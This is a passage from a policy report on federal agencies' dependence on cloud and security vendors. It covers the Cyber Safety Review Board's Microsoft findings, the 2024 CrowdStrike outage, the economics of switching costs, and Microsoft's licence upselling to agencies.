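- give customers a record of all access to their business data at no extra charge, and keep it for at least six months;
- log all access to signing keys, and keep those logs for at least two years after a key expires;
- report suspected attacks by foreign states to the US government, even where no law requires it;
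- correct significant errors in their public statements promptly;
- disclose all security flaws publicly, including those that customers don't need to fix.

The Board also asked providers and the government to develop a warning for victims that nobody could mistake for spam. Congressman Bacon thought Microsoft's first email to him looked fraudulent. He changed his password without using the email's link, and learned from the FBI about a month later that intruders had read his mail.

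Some of the Board's recommendations to the government would have given agencies better information about their vendors. The Board recommended that CISA check every year which safeguards the major providers were using and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. It also recommended that CISA and the White House budget office consider contract terms requiring providers to report attacks by foreign states. For FedRAMP, it proposed re-examining old authorisations periodically, setting up a technical advisory group, and tightening the logging rules, with the logs free to customers.

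The Board also proposed special FedRAMP reviews after especially high-impact events. Government security experts would examine a cloud service that FedRAMP had already authorised and recommend improvements, and their findings would help determine whether the authorisation should continue. Of the report's recommendations, this comes closest to a way to remove a vendor, because a provider that failed a review could in theory lose its place in the federal market. But the reviews would be optional, and the Board described their purpose as improving the service.

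### Whether the Board considered leaving Microsoft

In its 25 recommendations, the Board did not call for agencies to replace Microsoft, buy less from it, or prepare an alternative in case of another failure. It also did not estimate the cost of leaving or say that leaving was impossible. It began its recommendations to the government by saying that a diverse range of secure cloud services was important to the country, but the proposals that followed were about security standards, not about spreading purchases among more companies.

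The Board gathered a good deal of evidence about the benefit of having a different product (*B*), but none about the cost of moving to it (*S*).

The Board discussed Microsoft's size at length and treated it as a reason for the company to behave better. It pointed out that Microsoft has more than a billion customers and that its products support national security, the economy and public health. It concluded that Microsoft must meet the highest standards and that its reforms should be "rapid and substantial". The list includes the seventh ground for this reason, even though being widely used is not a security failure.

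The same facts could support a different conclusion, that the government should keep fewer of its mailboxes on a service where one stolen key can open almost any of them. The Board did not discuss this argument. Its chair, Robert Silvers, and deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, wrote in their opening message that some cloud services had become "as indispensable as electricity". People who think of a supplier this way will naturally try to make it safer rather than do without it. Electricity companies usually have regulators who can give them orders, but the Board could not give orders to Microsoft.

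There are several possible explanations for the report's silence on replacing Microsoft. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, had asked for an assessment of the intrusion and a broader review of cloud login security, and purchasing policy was not obviously part of either. Most of the reviewers were also officials of the government that would have had to switch vendors, including the Pentagon's chief information officer and the government's chief information security officer. They may have believed that nobody would act on a proposal to leave, or that a reformed Microsoft would still be the best supplier available. The report is good evidence that replacement was not on the agenda of the most thorough official inquiry into the breach, but its text doesn't show which explanation is right and can't show that lock-in was the reason.

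### What the Board could do, and what became of it

The Board could not compel companies to take part in its reviews or adopt its recommendations, and it thanked them in its report for participating voluntarily. Microsoft cooperated fully, in the Board's view, but its answer about legal privilege shows that its cooperation had limits. The Board's main power was publicity, which seems to have had some effect. Microsoft corrected its statement after months of questions, just as the Board was finishing its work, and the timing was probably not a coincidence.

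Publicity also led Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to testify before the House Homeland Security Committee in June 2024. In his written testimony, *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection*, Smith (2024) accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised. Uren had asked in April whether Microsoft would listen or whether the government should be "lining up its sticks". The Board had no power to penalize Microsoft, so any penalty would have to come from the agencies that bought the company's products, or from Congress.

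The Board's own position was also insecure. DHS (2023) had drafted a bill to establish it in law, but Congress had not passed one by the time the administration changed. On January 20, 2025, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security, Benjamine Huffman, ended the membership of everyone on the department's advisory committees, including the Board. In his memo, he cited a commitment to eliminating the misuse of resources and said members could reapply. The order also emptied the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

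When its members were dismissed, the Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telecommunications companies. CyberScoop's *Removal of Cyber Safety Review Board members sparks alarm from cyber pros* collected reactions. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, thought the dismissals would give the company a "free pass". Mark Green, the Republican chairman of the House committee that had questioned Smith, replied that a new administration should be free to choose new members or decide whether the Board was the best way to examine intrusions. JD Work, a professor at the National Defense University, objected to the Salt Typhoon review because he thought the Board was meant to study incidents after they had ended.

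The dismissal order applied to every advisory committee in the department and did not mention Microsoft, so there is little reason to read it as a favour to the company. But it left nobody on the Board to check whether Microsoft had carried out the recommendations.

In May 2025, four Democratic senators asked the new Secretary, Kristi Noem, to re-establish the Board. In a letter quoted by MeriTalk, they complained of "continued uncertainty" about its future. Rosenzweig (2026) wrote in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that, as of November 2026, the country still had no such board and had never received an independent review of Salt Typhoon.

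Rosenzweig was writing after a week of serious outages, one of which took down Microsoft's Outlook email for nearly a day. Microsoft blamed a configuration problem and may well have been right. But unlike in 2023, when the company blamed a crash dump, there was no independent panel to check its explanation.

Members of Congress have proposed replacements with a wider remit. In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a federal board that would investigate AI-driven cyberattacks (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November, during the outages, a bipartisan bill proposed a cyber and AI review board. Its sponsors also wanted safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use and closer coordination between CISA and technology providers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

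## The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) attributes this figure to Microsoft, which said it was less than 1% of all Windows devices. The disruption was far larger than that percentage suggests because the machines belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and government agencies.

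### How a settings file crashed Windows

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer it protects. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can detect when programs start and files change, block malicious programs and files, and stop an intruder from switching it off. When an ordinary program fails, the rest of the computer usually keeps running, but a failure in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

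CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updated the sensor. It tested new versions of the software, tried them on its own machines and then released them in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. Between versions it sent "rapid response content", small settings files that defined the suspicious behaviour the sensor looked for. The company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day and sent each one to all customers at once, according to testimony from a September 2024 hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025). Customers could not delay them. CrowdStrike did not treat the files as code, although a bad one could crash the kernel.

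The fault dated from February 2024, when CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect a new kind of attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the feature's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch caused no problems for almost five months because every rule that used the feature had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed to look up the missing value.

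On July 19, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a match in the 21st field. The sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows. Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive who testified at the hearing, compared this to moving a chess piece to a square that isn't on the board.

Several checks missed the mistake. The automated tests during development used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test in March also used a rule that matched any value. The validator, a program that checked each file before release, was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply all 21 values, and it approved the file. The sensor did not check the length of the list before reading from it. Four earlier rules for the same feature had worked without trouble, which added to the company's confidence.

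CrowdStrike relied on the validator and did not run each new file on its own computers before releasing it. This is probably the hardest omission to defend. The sensor crashed the next time Windows sent it the relevant kind of notification, so a trial on a few ordinary machines would very likely have exposed the problem.

### Why the repair took days

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC, shortly after midnight in Washington, and withdrew it at 05:27. Computers that came online after that were not affected. But a computer that had already crashed often could not stay on long enough to download the correction, because the sensor starts early in the boot process. Some machines recovered after several restarts. For many others, someone had to go to the computer, restart it, delete the file and restart it again.

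CrowdStrike later offered a USB drive that deleted the file automatically, and on July 22 it introduced a method that didn't require anyone to be at the machine. By July 29, the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the outage. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the repair was essentially complete.

Some customers took much longer than others to restore service. Most airlines had recovered after the first weekend, but Delta had cancelled more than 5,500 flights by Monday, July 22. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage affected a quarter of Fortune 500 companies and cost them $5.4 billion. Representative Eric Swalwell, who quoted the estimate at the hearing, gave no figure for the federal government.

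### Effects on federal agencies

The Social Security Administration seems to have had the most trouble, according to FedScoop's *Federal government agencies affected by worldwide IT outage*. Federal News Network's *Crowdstrike outage* reported that the agency closed its field offices on Friday but that its phone lines kept working. The offices reopened on Monday, according to MeriTalk, so the public lost one working day of in-person service.

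Other agencies had smaller or less visible problems. At least 5,000 workstations went down at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, and a source thought repairs might take more than a week, according to SC Media's *More US agencies report CrowdStrike outage-related disruptions*. The national organ transplant network had disruptions for nearly an hour. The Patent and Trademark Office announced in *CrowdStrike Outage Resolved* (2024), last updated on July 30, that all affected employees were back online. Customs and Border Protection had processing delays, and the outage disrupted some Indian Health Service clinics.

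Some agencies worked around the failure. Staff at the Department of Homeland Security who couldn't log in to their desktops used phones, virtual desktops or web applications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IT Outage from CrowdStrike’s Update* (2024). The Federal Emergency Management Agency had problems with some systems but reported no effect on its lifesaving work. The outage disrupted local emergency services more seriously. In Phoenix, 911 operators recorded callers' details by hand, and police in Middletown, Ohio, could not receive 911 calls.

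The outage also hit CISA, which had chosen CrowdStrike in 2021 to help protect civilian agencies' networks. CISA's public alert, *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), directed readers to the company's repair instructions and warned about criminals exploiting the confusion. CISA did not order agencies to disconnect Falcon, although it had ordered them to disconnect Orion. Such an order would have made little sense, because CrowdStrike had already withdrawn the file and agencies would have lost their protection against attacks.

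### The hearing and the company's changes

Meyers apologised to the House subcommittee on cybersecurity on September 24, 2024. The members were mostly friendly. Mark Green, the chairman of the full committee, praised his humility, and Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, told him that "we need CrowdStrike to be effective and successful". Representative William Timmons asked how the company would compensate people who had missed flights or lost business, but Meyers talked only about helping customers get their systems running. No member proposed that agencies stop using Falcon.

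By then CrowdStrike had made the sensor check the length of the list and changed its development tools to reject a mismatch in the number of fields. It had also hired two outside firms to review its code and quality controls. The most important change was to the release process. CrowdStrike now tests each content update on its own systems, sends it to customers who have volunteered to receive updates early, and then releases it generally. Customers can delay or refuse an update, and Meyers said the company could not override their choice.

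Green thought a staged release would have prevented the outage. It would at least have made the outage much smaller, because the machines crashed quickly and the first customers to get the update would have revealed the fault. But staged releases also delay the latest threat information for customers in later groups. CrowdStrike said it would keep sending updates as often as it thought necessary.

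CrowdStrike said less about its general standards. Almost two dozen former employees had told the news site Semafor that the company put speed ahead of quality. The company denied in writing that poor quality control had caused the outage, but when Green asked how many employees had complained about quality in the past year, it gave no number. Andrew Garbarino, the subcommittee's chairman, asked whether the company had analysed the security impact of changes before making them in its FedRAMP environments. CrowdStrike described its new release controls but did not say whether it had done the analysis.

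### What customers did next

CrowdStrike's business grew strongly after the outage. Its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its subscriptions, reached $6.26 billion at the end of October 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026). That was 27% more than a year earlier and included a record $419.2 million added in the latest quarter. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) attributes the growth to customers moving more of their security work onto Falcon.

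Like SolarWinds's renewal rates, these figures show that customers did not leave en masse, though a modest number may have left. Neither set of figures separates federal agencies from other customers.

There is less evidence about federal customers. In its written answers after the hearing, CrowdStrike referred to continuing partnerships with federal agencies, including those in its FedRAMP environments, and did not mention any that had left. The company had an obvious interest in presenting these relationships favorably. Outsiders would struggle to check its account, because even GSA may not know which agencies use the product. In a September 2024 letter (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024), Senators Brian Schatz and Peter Welch asked whether GSA could provide a full list of agencies that used CrowdStrike and, if not, who could.

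### Why staying was easier to justify

Agencies had better reasons to keep Falcon than to keep Orion or Exchange Online. The outage was an accident with a known cause, which CrowdStrike fixed before most agencies could have chosen a replacement.

| Failure | Time until customers had a fix | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 17 days from CISA's order to its approval of a version the NSA had examined | Whether the intruders had found other flaws in Orion |
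| Microsoft | 8 days from the State Department's call to cancellation of the key | How the intruders got the key, and whether they took others |
| CrowdStrike | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, and up to ten days or so to repair most machines | Whether weak testing had let other mistakes through |

CrowdStrike published its full explanation on August 6, 18 days after the outage. The company's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) said a third-party review had confirmed that attackers could not exploit the bug. Outsiders could check much of the explanation because the crashes left records on customers' own machines, and Microsoft published its own analysis of them. After the 2023 email breach, by contrast, the decisive evidence was inside Microsoft's systems.

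The case for staying with CrowdStrike had weaknesses too. Symantec, another security company, had crashed its customers' Windows computers with a faulty update in 2007. It then began releasing updates in stages, moved code out of the kernel, and built a way for crashed computers to recover automatically. CrowdStrike therefore had 17 years' warning about this kind of accident. Swalwell compared CrowdStrike's failure to learn from Symantec with Microsoft's failure to adopt its rivals' safeguards. But Symantec's accident also shows that switching vendors would not have guaranteed safety.

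The outage probably raised *B*, the benefit of having a different product, only a little. An agency could reasonably have kept Falcon even if switching had been cheap, so keeping it is weak evidence of lock-in.

### Many organisations failing at once

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the full committee, wanted the government to make sure it had enough different vendors, because so many companies and agencies relied on CrowdStrike that one error could stop them all. Schatz and Welch made a similar argument to GSA, particularly about software with kernel access.

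Swalwell put CrowdStrike's share of the market for this kind of security software at 17.7%, the largest of any company. That is far from a monopoly, but the outage was so damaging because important organisations were over-represented among its customers, which included 298 of the Fortune 500 and 43 of the 50 states, and because the company updated all of them at once.

An agency that replaces Falcon with another company's sensor keeps much of the same exposure. Meyers said that every security product he could think of used the kernel, and that protecting Windows without it would be very difficult. He was defending his company, but others agree about the difficulty. Microsoft met security vendors in September 2024 to discuss moving more of their work out of the kernel. More than a year later, the analyst Allie Mellen called the effort unfinished and "very difficult" in IT Brew's *How did CrowdStrike's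 outage impact IT teams?* (2025). The exposure may not be identical, though, because rivals may differ in how much they do in the kernel and how carefully they release updates.

Moving everyone to a new vendor is different from using several vendors. Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has a 2% chance per year of crashing every computer it protects. If the whole government uses one vendor, it has a 2% chance of losing all its computers at once, and moving everyone to an equally reliable rival doesn't change that chance. If half the computers use each of two vendors, and their failures are independent, the chance of losing everything in the same year falls to 0.04%, but the chance of losing exactly half rises from zero to about 3.9%. The average number of computers lost is the same in both cases, so using two vendors helps only if losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing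 half.

That is probably true of emergency services, where a working call centre can sometimes cover for one that is down. It is less clear for an office that needs all its computers to do its job. Using two vendors also means paying for two products and training staff on both. Meyers argued that having many customers on one system makes each of them safer, because information from an attack on one helps the system protect the rest. This is a sales argument, but a plausible one, and dividing customers between vendors would lose some of that benefit.

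Staged release is a cheaper way to limit simultaneous failures, because a bad update reaches only a small group before the vendor stops it. It works well for faults that appear immediately, as this one did. It would have done little against the Orion backdoor, which customers ran for months without noticing.

Agencies can also prepare to work without the product for a while, whichever vendor they choose. GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), written after the outage, warned that federal agencies did not always make such contingency plans or test the ones they had.

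## What it costs an agency to switch vendors

In August 2021, the Department of Agriculture (USDA) asked for bids to supply its email, office software and cloud storage, and said it would accept only Microsoft products. Westwind, a small business that wanted to offer Google Workspace, complained to GAO, which rules on disputes over federal purchases. To defend the restriction, USDA had to explain what leaving Microsoft would involve, and GAO's *Westwind Computer Products, Inc* (2021) records that explanation.

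USDA had used Microsoft's tools for more than 20 years, and over 96% of its systems ran Windows. It had about 122,531 users and 7,500 field offices. It estimated that switching to other products would take at least three years in normal conditions, and that moving all its data would take at least four because working from home had created extra data. Food safety, wildfire and school lunch programmes had connected their own systems to the Microsoft software, and USDA could not risk interrupting them. It expected a "multi-year and multi-million-dollar effort" with hundreds of technicians and a lot of retraining.

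Westwind replied that USDA had estimated the cost of the wrong switch. Much of the estimated work was replacing Windows on servers and staff computers, but USDA could have kept Windows because Google Workspace runs in a web browser. GAO also found that USDA had not based its research on an assessment of Google's product. USDA had met with Google twice, and its other material on Google included two one-page price lists for training and a one-page diagram.

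GAO upheld the complaint that December. An agency can insist on one brand only if its market research indicates that similar products do not meet its needs or cannot be modified to meet them. USDA had instead argued that switching would be slow and risky. GAO did not find that switching would be easy, but it told USDA to write a better justification or open the competition to other brands.

The ruling does not seem to have led USDA to leave Microsoft. HigherGov's *FY26 USDA OCIO Microsoft Enterprise Software Agreement*, a commercial site's copy of a government purchasing forecast, lists 98,000 Microsoft G5 licences, with the next competition expected in 2032.

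### The parts of a switching cost

Farrell and Klemperer trace switching costs to investments that a customer has to repeat for a new seller. A large agency makes many such investments across different offices and budgets, so no single bill shows the total.

Moving data is one of the largest costs. Mailboxes, documents and records have to arrive in the new system complete and readable. Plain text converts easily, but spreadsheets often contain small programs written for the original software, and other systems may require files in a particular format. USDA required its new software to support existing applications "without the need for programming modifications", which would have excluded any rival product that needed even modest changes to those applications.

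Login systems are especially hard to replace because other products depend on them. An agency can save work by changing its email service and keeping its Microsoft login service, but it also keeps part of the risk, because the key stolen in 2023 could have worked for much more than email.

Each replacement also needs its own authorization to operate, which takes security staff time. Retraining costs are small per person but add up across a large agency. If each USDA user lost ten hours to learning new software, and an hour of staff time cost $50 (both invented figures), the lost time would be worth about $61 million.

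During the move, the agency has to run both systems. It pays two vendors, keeps the data consistent between the products and defends both against attack. The longer the move takes, the more this costs, which is one reason USDA's estimate of three or four years matters.

Contract terms can make a gradual exit expensive. The procurement consultant Michael Garland quotes one from Oracle's support policy in *Defeating Vendor Lock-in and Gaining Pricing Power* (2025), a paper supported by NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Microsoft's competitors. When a customer drops some of its licences, Oracle can raise the support price for the rest, up to the total the customer paid before. The customer may therefore save nothing on support until it has dropped every licence.

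Finally, the new product may do less than the old one. The agency might lose security tools that came with its old licence, or visibility into its network, as agencies did when they switched off Orion. Unlike the cost of moving, this loss lasts as long as the agency uses the replacement. If the replacement is better, the agency gains instead. For an AI model, lost capability may matter more than the cost of moving.

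Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish learning costs, which a customer incurs once, from transactional costs, which it incurs again if it returns to its old vendor. An agency whose staff know two products can go back to the first one without much retraining, but it still has to move its data again.

### How lock-in affects price and quality

Farrell and Klemperer use a model of two identical companies, one customer and two periods to show how switching costs affect prices. Suppose supplying the product costs either company $100 per period and switching costs the customer $60. In the second period, the rival cannot charge less than $100 without losing money. The company that won the first sale can therefore charge just under $160, because leaving would cost the customer $100 for the product and $60 for the move. Both companies know the winner will earn that extra $60, so they bid the price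 of the first sale down to $40.

The early bargain makes up for the later overcharge, so the customer pays $200 over the two periods, the same as it would have without switching costs. Lock-in does no harm overall. But Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, argues that markets usually work less well than this. Most theoretical models find that switching costs raise companies' profits. The limited laboratory evidence supports this, although little convincing evidence comes from real markets.

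The simple model doesn't fit long federal relationships well. Any bargain USDA got when it first chose Microsoft was decades old by 2021 and didn't help the officials then paying the bills. A vendor can also offer new bargains, such as free upgrades, that extend the lock-in to more products.

If a vendor has to charge all its customers the same price and many of them are locked in, it gains more by charging a high price than by cutting the price to win new customers. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. A cheaper rival can then win new customers, but few large agencies are choosing office software for the first time.

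A vendor could also use its advantage to neglect quality. In the example above, it could keep the price at $100 and let the product's value to the customer fall by up to $60 before the customer had reason to leave. Vendors may be tempted to cut spending on security because customers can't easily observe it, and careful engineering is harder to specify precisely in a contract than a price.

Klemperer makes a separate argument based on network effects. If customers believe that a company like Microsoft could always win the market back by offering the highest quality, they may all keep choosing it even if it never does. Both arguments are consistent with the Cyber Safety Review Board's criticism of Microsoft's security culture, but neither shows that lock-in caused the problem. Companies without locked-in customers also make serious security mistakes.

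Some direct evidence about federal buyers comes from mainframes they bought in the 1970s. Greenstein (1993), in *Did Installed Base Given an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages*, found that an agency was likely to buy a new system from its existing vendor, and that compatibility with the equipment it already owned also affected its choice. According to Farrell and Klemperer, the study controlled for other reasons why a vendor might suit an agency.

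Greenstein attributed IBM's apparent disadvantage with agencies largely to incompatibilities within the company's own product line. These incompatibilities probably hurt IBM because a customer that has to convert its programs anyway has much less reason to stay. Agencies may have a similar opportunity to switch vendors when they move from their own machines to the cloud, since they have to pay for a migration whichever vendor they choose.

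Greenstein (1995), in *Lock-in and the costs of switching mainframe computer vendors*, found from federal agencies' own studies of switching costs that lock-in had been important in several well-documented cases. But many other factors had weakened it, and it was unclear whether it had mattered more widely.

### When removal is worth the cost

A simple rule combines the cost of leaving with the risk of staying. An agency should remove a product when

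*p* × *L* > *S* + *V*

Here *p* is the chance of serious harm if the agency stays, *L* is the agency's share of the resulting loss, *S* is the one-off cost of moving, and *V* is the value of the capability it loses by moving. All four should cover the same period, such as the years until the agency would have replaced the product anyway. *p* × *L* replaces *B*, the benefit of having the new product. The earlier comparison included lost capability in *S*. They are separate here because extra money can pay for a move without making the replacement more capable.

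The agency gains by leaving if the risk of a serious failure is above (*S* + *V*) / *L*, where *S* is the cost of moving, *V* is the value of the lost capability, and *L* is the loss the agency would bear from a failure. In an invented example, moving costs $200 million, the lost capability is worth $100 million, and a serious failure would cause a loss of $10 billion. If the agency bears the whole loss, the threshold is $300 million divided by $10 billion, or 3%.

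Agencies rarely bear the whole loss. When the Social Security Administration closed its field offices during the CrowdStrike outage, people who needed help that day bore much of the loss. If the agency in the example bears only a tenth of the loss, *L* is $1 billion and the threshold rises to 30%.

| Arrangement | Agency's cost of leaving | Agency's share of the loss | Threshold for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
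| Agency pays for the move and bears the whole loss | $300 million | $10 billion | 3% |
| Agency pays for the move and bears a tenth of the loss | $300 million | $1 billion | 30% |
| Congress pays for the move and the agency bears a tenth of the loss | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |

If the risk is between 3% and 30%, switching vendors would benefit the country, but the agency has good reason not to switch. At a risk of 10%, for instance, the expected loss to everyone is $1 billion, more than three times the cost of leaving. The agency's expected share is only $100 million, so it stays, even if its officials understand the risk perfectly.

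The last row of the table shows that central funding would reduce this problem but not solve it. An order from Congress or the White House could go further because it would take the decision away from the agency.

The officials who decide may have even less incentive to switch than their agencies do. Garland argues that a failed switch can damage their reputations, while a successful one brings them no reward. Past budget practice also gave agencies little reason to save money, since they tended to request the previous year's spending on a product plus an increase.

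The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the chance that Microsoft will have another serious breach that harms a particular agency. Nobody can estimate it with much confidence, but the rule is still useful because an official only has to judge whether *p* is above the threshold. That is much easier when the two numbers are far apart, for example when the threshold is 3% and the official thinks the risk is at least 10%.

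### What agencies pay to stay

Agencies often do not know how much lock-in costs them. In GAO's study of restrictive licences, three of the six agencies had to pay again for licences they already owned in order to use the software in the cloud. Two faced extra fees for running a vendor's software on another company's cloud, and one paid a conversion fee. None of them could tell GAO how much these terms had added to its costs, although one was still working out the amount with its vendor.

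Officials told GAO that restrictive licences had not been a significant issue. They may have been right, but they had not measured the cost, so they had little basis for judging. Some agencies found ways round the restrictions. Two bought licences from different suppliers, and one negotiated other contract terms that offset the cost of buying its licences again.

Some lock-in came from how agencies had configured their software rather than from restrictive terms. Officials said their agencies had set it up to work with particular large cloud providers and that changing would be "cost prohibitive". Better contracts would do little to reduce this kind of switching cost.

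Garland argues that poor records make the problem worse. The Commerce Department, for example, reported having 140 Microsoft products but could not say what it had paid for them or how many copies it had deployed. An agency in that position would struggle to estimate the cost of leaving Microsoft because it does not know exactly what it would have to replace.

The best available price comparison is also Garland's. In June 2025, the published government price of Google Workspace was $393.90 a year less per user than the cheapest version of Microsoft's office suite with comparable AI features. Garland multiplied this by about 2.5 million licences to get a possible saving of $1 billion a year. Google estimated a saving of $2 billion over three years.

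At that price difference, an agency with as many users as USDA had in 2021 would pay about $48 million more a year to keep Microsoft. If switching cost less than about $193 million, the agency would recover the cost within four years. But these were list prices for single licences. Large buyers can negotiate, and GSA announced discounts on Microsoft products that September, so the real difference may be much smaller. Some agencies may also pay more because they think Microsoft's product is better.

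According to Garland, the Department of Veterans Affairs' previous Microsoft contract averaged $533 million a year, and its new five-year contract averages $940 million a year. Garland thinks most of the money buys the same office software the department has used for decades. If so, the increase looks like the overcharge in the economic model, but the department may also have bought more products or more expensive licences.

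Garland's figures for the growth of Microsoft's federal business are less convincing. Garland reports that federal revenue rose from $1.3 billion in 2015 to $3.79 billion in 2024 and describes this as growth of almost 300%, but the increase is about 192%. Garland also claims that the federal business grew twice as fast as the rest of the company. Revenue for the whole company grew 162%, so the federal business grew only somewhat faster.

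Garland also says Microsoft has 85% of the federal market for office software. This is the Omdia figure that Google helped pay for, and the press release Garland cites describes it as a share of the US public sector, which is broader than the federal market. The figure therefore doesn't measure Microsoft's federal share, though that share may be similar.

Microsoft has a different explanation for its customers' loyalty. At the June 2024 hearing, Brad Smith said that public-sector customers "don't want to switch" and want the company to get security right. In a CyberScoop opinion piece, *Microsoft’s software licensing playbook is a national security risk*, the head of a group that campaigns on software licensing replied that Microsoft had effectively removed those customers' choice. Both had an interest in the answer, and both could be right, since an agency that expects a move to take four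 years will probably not want to make it.

### An agency that moved

GSA moved its 17,000 employees to Google's office software in 2011. Garland calls GSA the only sizeable federal agency to have standardised on Google Workspace, and sees the move as proof that agencies can manage switching costs.

The example is most useful as evidence against the argument that an agency has to use the same office software as the agencies around it. GSA works with the whole government, most of which uses Microsoft's products, and it has kept Google's for about 15 years. The move is limited evidence of what a larger department would pay. USDA had about seven times as many users in 2021, as well as thousands of field offices and many connected systems. GSA also replaced only one set of products, which is much easier than removing everything a vendor supplies.

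Days after Google announced its contract with GSA, Microsoft announced that USDA, already a Microsoft customer, would move to Microsoft's cloud services, according to eWeek's *Microsoft USDA Cloud Contract Highlights Growing Google Competition*. The project had been under way for six months and was due to start moving users within four weeks. USDA could therefore prepare a large migration fairly quickly when it stayed with the same vendor, although it still had to move its users.

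Google had also sued the government that November, alleging that the Department of the Interior had unfairly restricted its bid for an email contract. Microsoft eventually won that contract, which was worth an estimated $59 million over five years. More than a decade later, Westwind made a similar complaint about USDA.

### Whether the next vendor would be safer

An agency that leaves one vendor still has to trust another, and the simple rule leaves this out. If *q* is the chance of equally serious harm with the new vendor, the agency gains by leaving only when

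(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *S* + *V*

In the example where the agency bears the whole $10 billion loss, suppose the old vendor has a 4% chance of a serious failure and the new vendor has a 2% chance. Switching reduces the expected loss by $200 million, which is less than the $300 million cost of leaving. The agency would therefore lose money on average by switching, even though 4% is above the original rule's 3% threshold for leaving.

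This is a strong objection to removing a vendor just because it failed. The failure is evidence of weak security, but the vendor may have fixed the cause, and investigators may have examined that vendor more closely than any of its rivals. The safeguards that Microsoft's rivals already had in 2023 suggest that *q* was lower for forged logins, though not necessarily for other kinds of failure. Switching vendors can also raise *q* temporarily, because staff have to defend two systems while still learning one of them.

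The objection is a much weaker argument against making it easier to leave. In the two-company example, if the switching cost fell from $60 to $10, the customer would have reason to leave once the vendor charged over $10 more than its rival or cut more than $10 worth of quality. An agency could benefit from a lower switching cost even if it never switched.

Garland proposes that the government require agencies to divide software contracts between vendors whose products work together, perhaps giving one 80% of the business and the other 20%. The agency would pay some of the switching cost in advance by training staff on the second product and getting it approved, so it could move more users to that product after a failure. Critics could reasonably object to the cost of supporting two products, but Garland argues that common standards would make the products easier to run together and that competition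 would lower prices.

The split would protect an agency only if the two products could fail separately. If they shared a login service, a stolen signing key could expose both.

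## Repairing the vendor and buying more from it

An agency that keeps a vendor after a security failure still needs a safer product. With cloud software, only the vendor can correct the code, and it usually holds the logs that show what the intruders did, so much of the remedy has to come from the vendor. It can add the remedy to every licence at no extra charge, but if it offers the remedy only in a more expensive licence, the failure can lead to new sales.

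Grotto argued in 2022 that lock-in makes the second choice more attractive. A vendor whose customers can't easily leave can put weaker security in its cheaper licences and charge more for better protection. Microsoft had a $15 billion security business at the time, and part of that business was selling customers protection for Microsoft's own products.

### Paying for logs after SolarWinds

The SolarWinds attack was also a problem for Microsoft. Once inside a network, the intruders often exploited known weaknesses in how customers had set up Microsoft 365, which let them reach cloud accounts and hide their tracks. They did the same to victims that had never used Orion. In a 2024 investigation of Microsoft's federal sales, ProPublica reported that one of the company's engineers had warned for years about a flaw that the intruders used.

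Many federal employees had the cheaper G3 licence, which lacked security features that might have revealed the attack. At a hearing in February 2021, Representative Jim Langevin asked Brad Smith whether Microsoft treated security as a profit centre. Smith replied that the company expected a return on everything except its philanthropy.

Grotto wrote that Microsoft at first planned to charge agencies for the extra logging and offered it free for a year only after lawmakers complained. Fewer agencies than Microsoft had hoped adopted the free logging tool, Advanced Audit. Steve Faehl, the security leader for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that this was a "lesson learned".

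In August 2021, the White House budget office ordered agencies to keep better logs, citing SolarWinds as a reason. Agencies needed more storage and tools to comply with the order, known as M-21-31, and the following February Microsoft announced a discounted package to help them. Grotto thought the company had in effect turned a free service into a paid one after agencies came to rely on it. But Grotto also found it "baffling" that the government, or any large organisation, would lack adequate logging, so agencies deserve some of the blame.

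### The White House offer

President Biden met the heads of large technology companies that August and asked them to help improve the country's cyber defences. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services to help agencies upgrade their security.

The administration had wanted Microsoft to include its advanced security tools in the licences agencies already had. A Microsoft executive told ProPublica that giving the tools away permanently was out of the question. The company instead offered the security features of the G5 licence free for up to a year, with consultants to install them. The G5 retailed for almost 60% more than the G3, and Microsoft had struggled for years to sell the G5 to agencies, many of which already had similar tools from other vendors.

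Eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer told ProPublica how the trial became paid use. Consultants worked inside the agencies, switching on the new features and training staff to use them. Salespeople told agencies to save money by dropping competing products, which the G5 had made redundant. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen vendors or more. When the free period ended, an agency that had followed this advice could either pay for the G5 or buy and install replacements for everything it had dropped.

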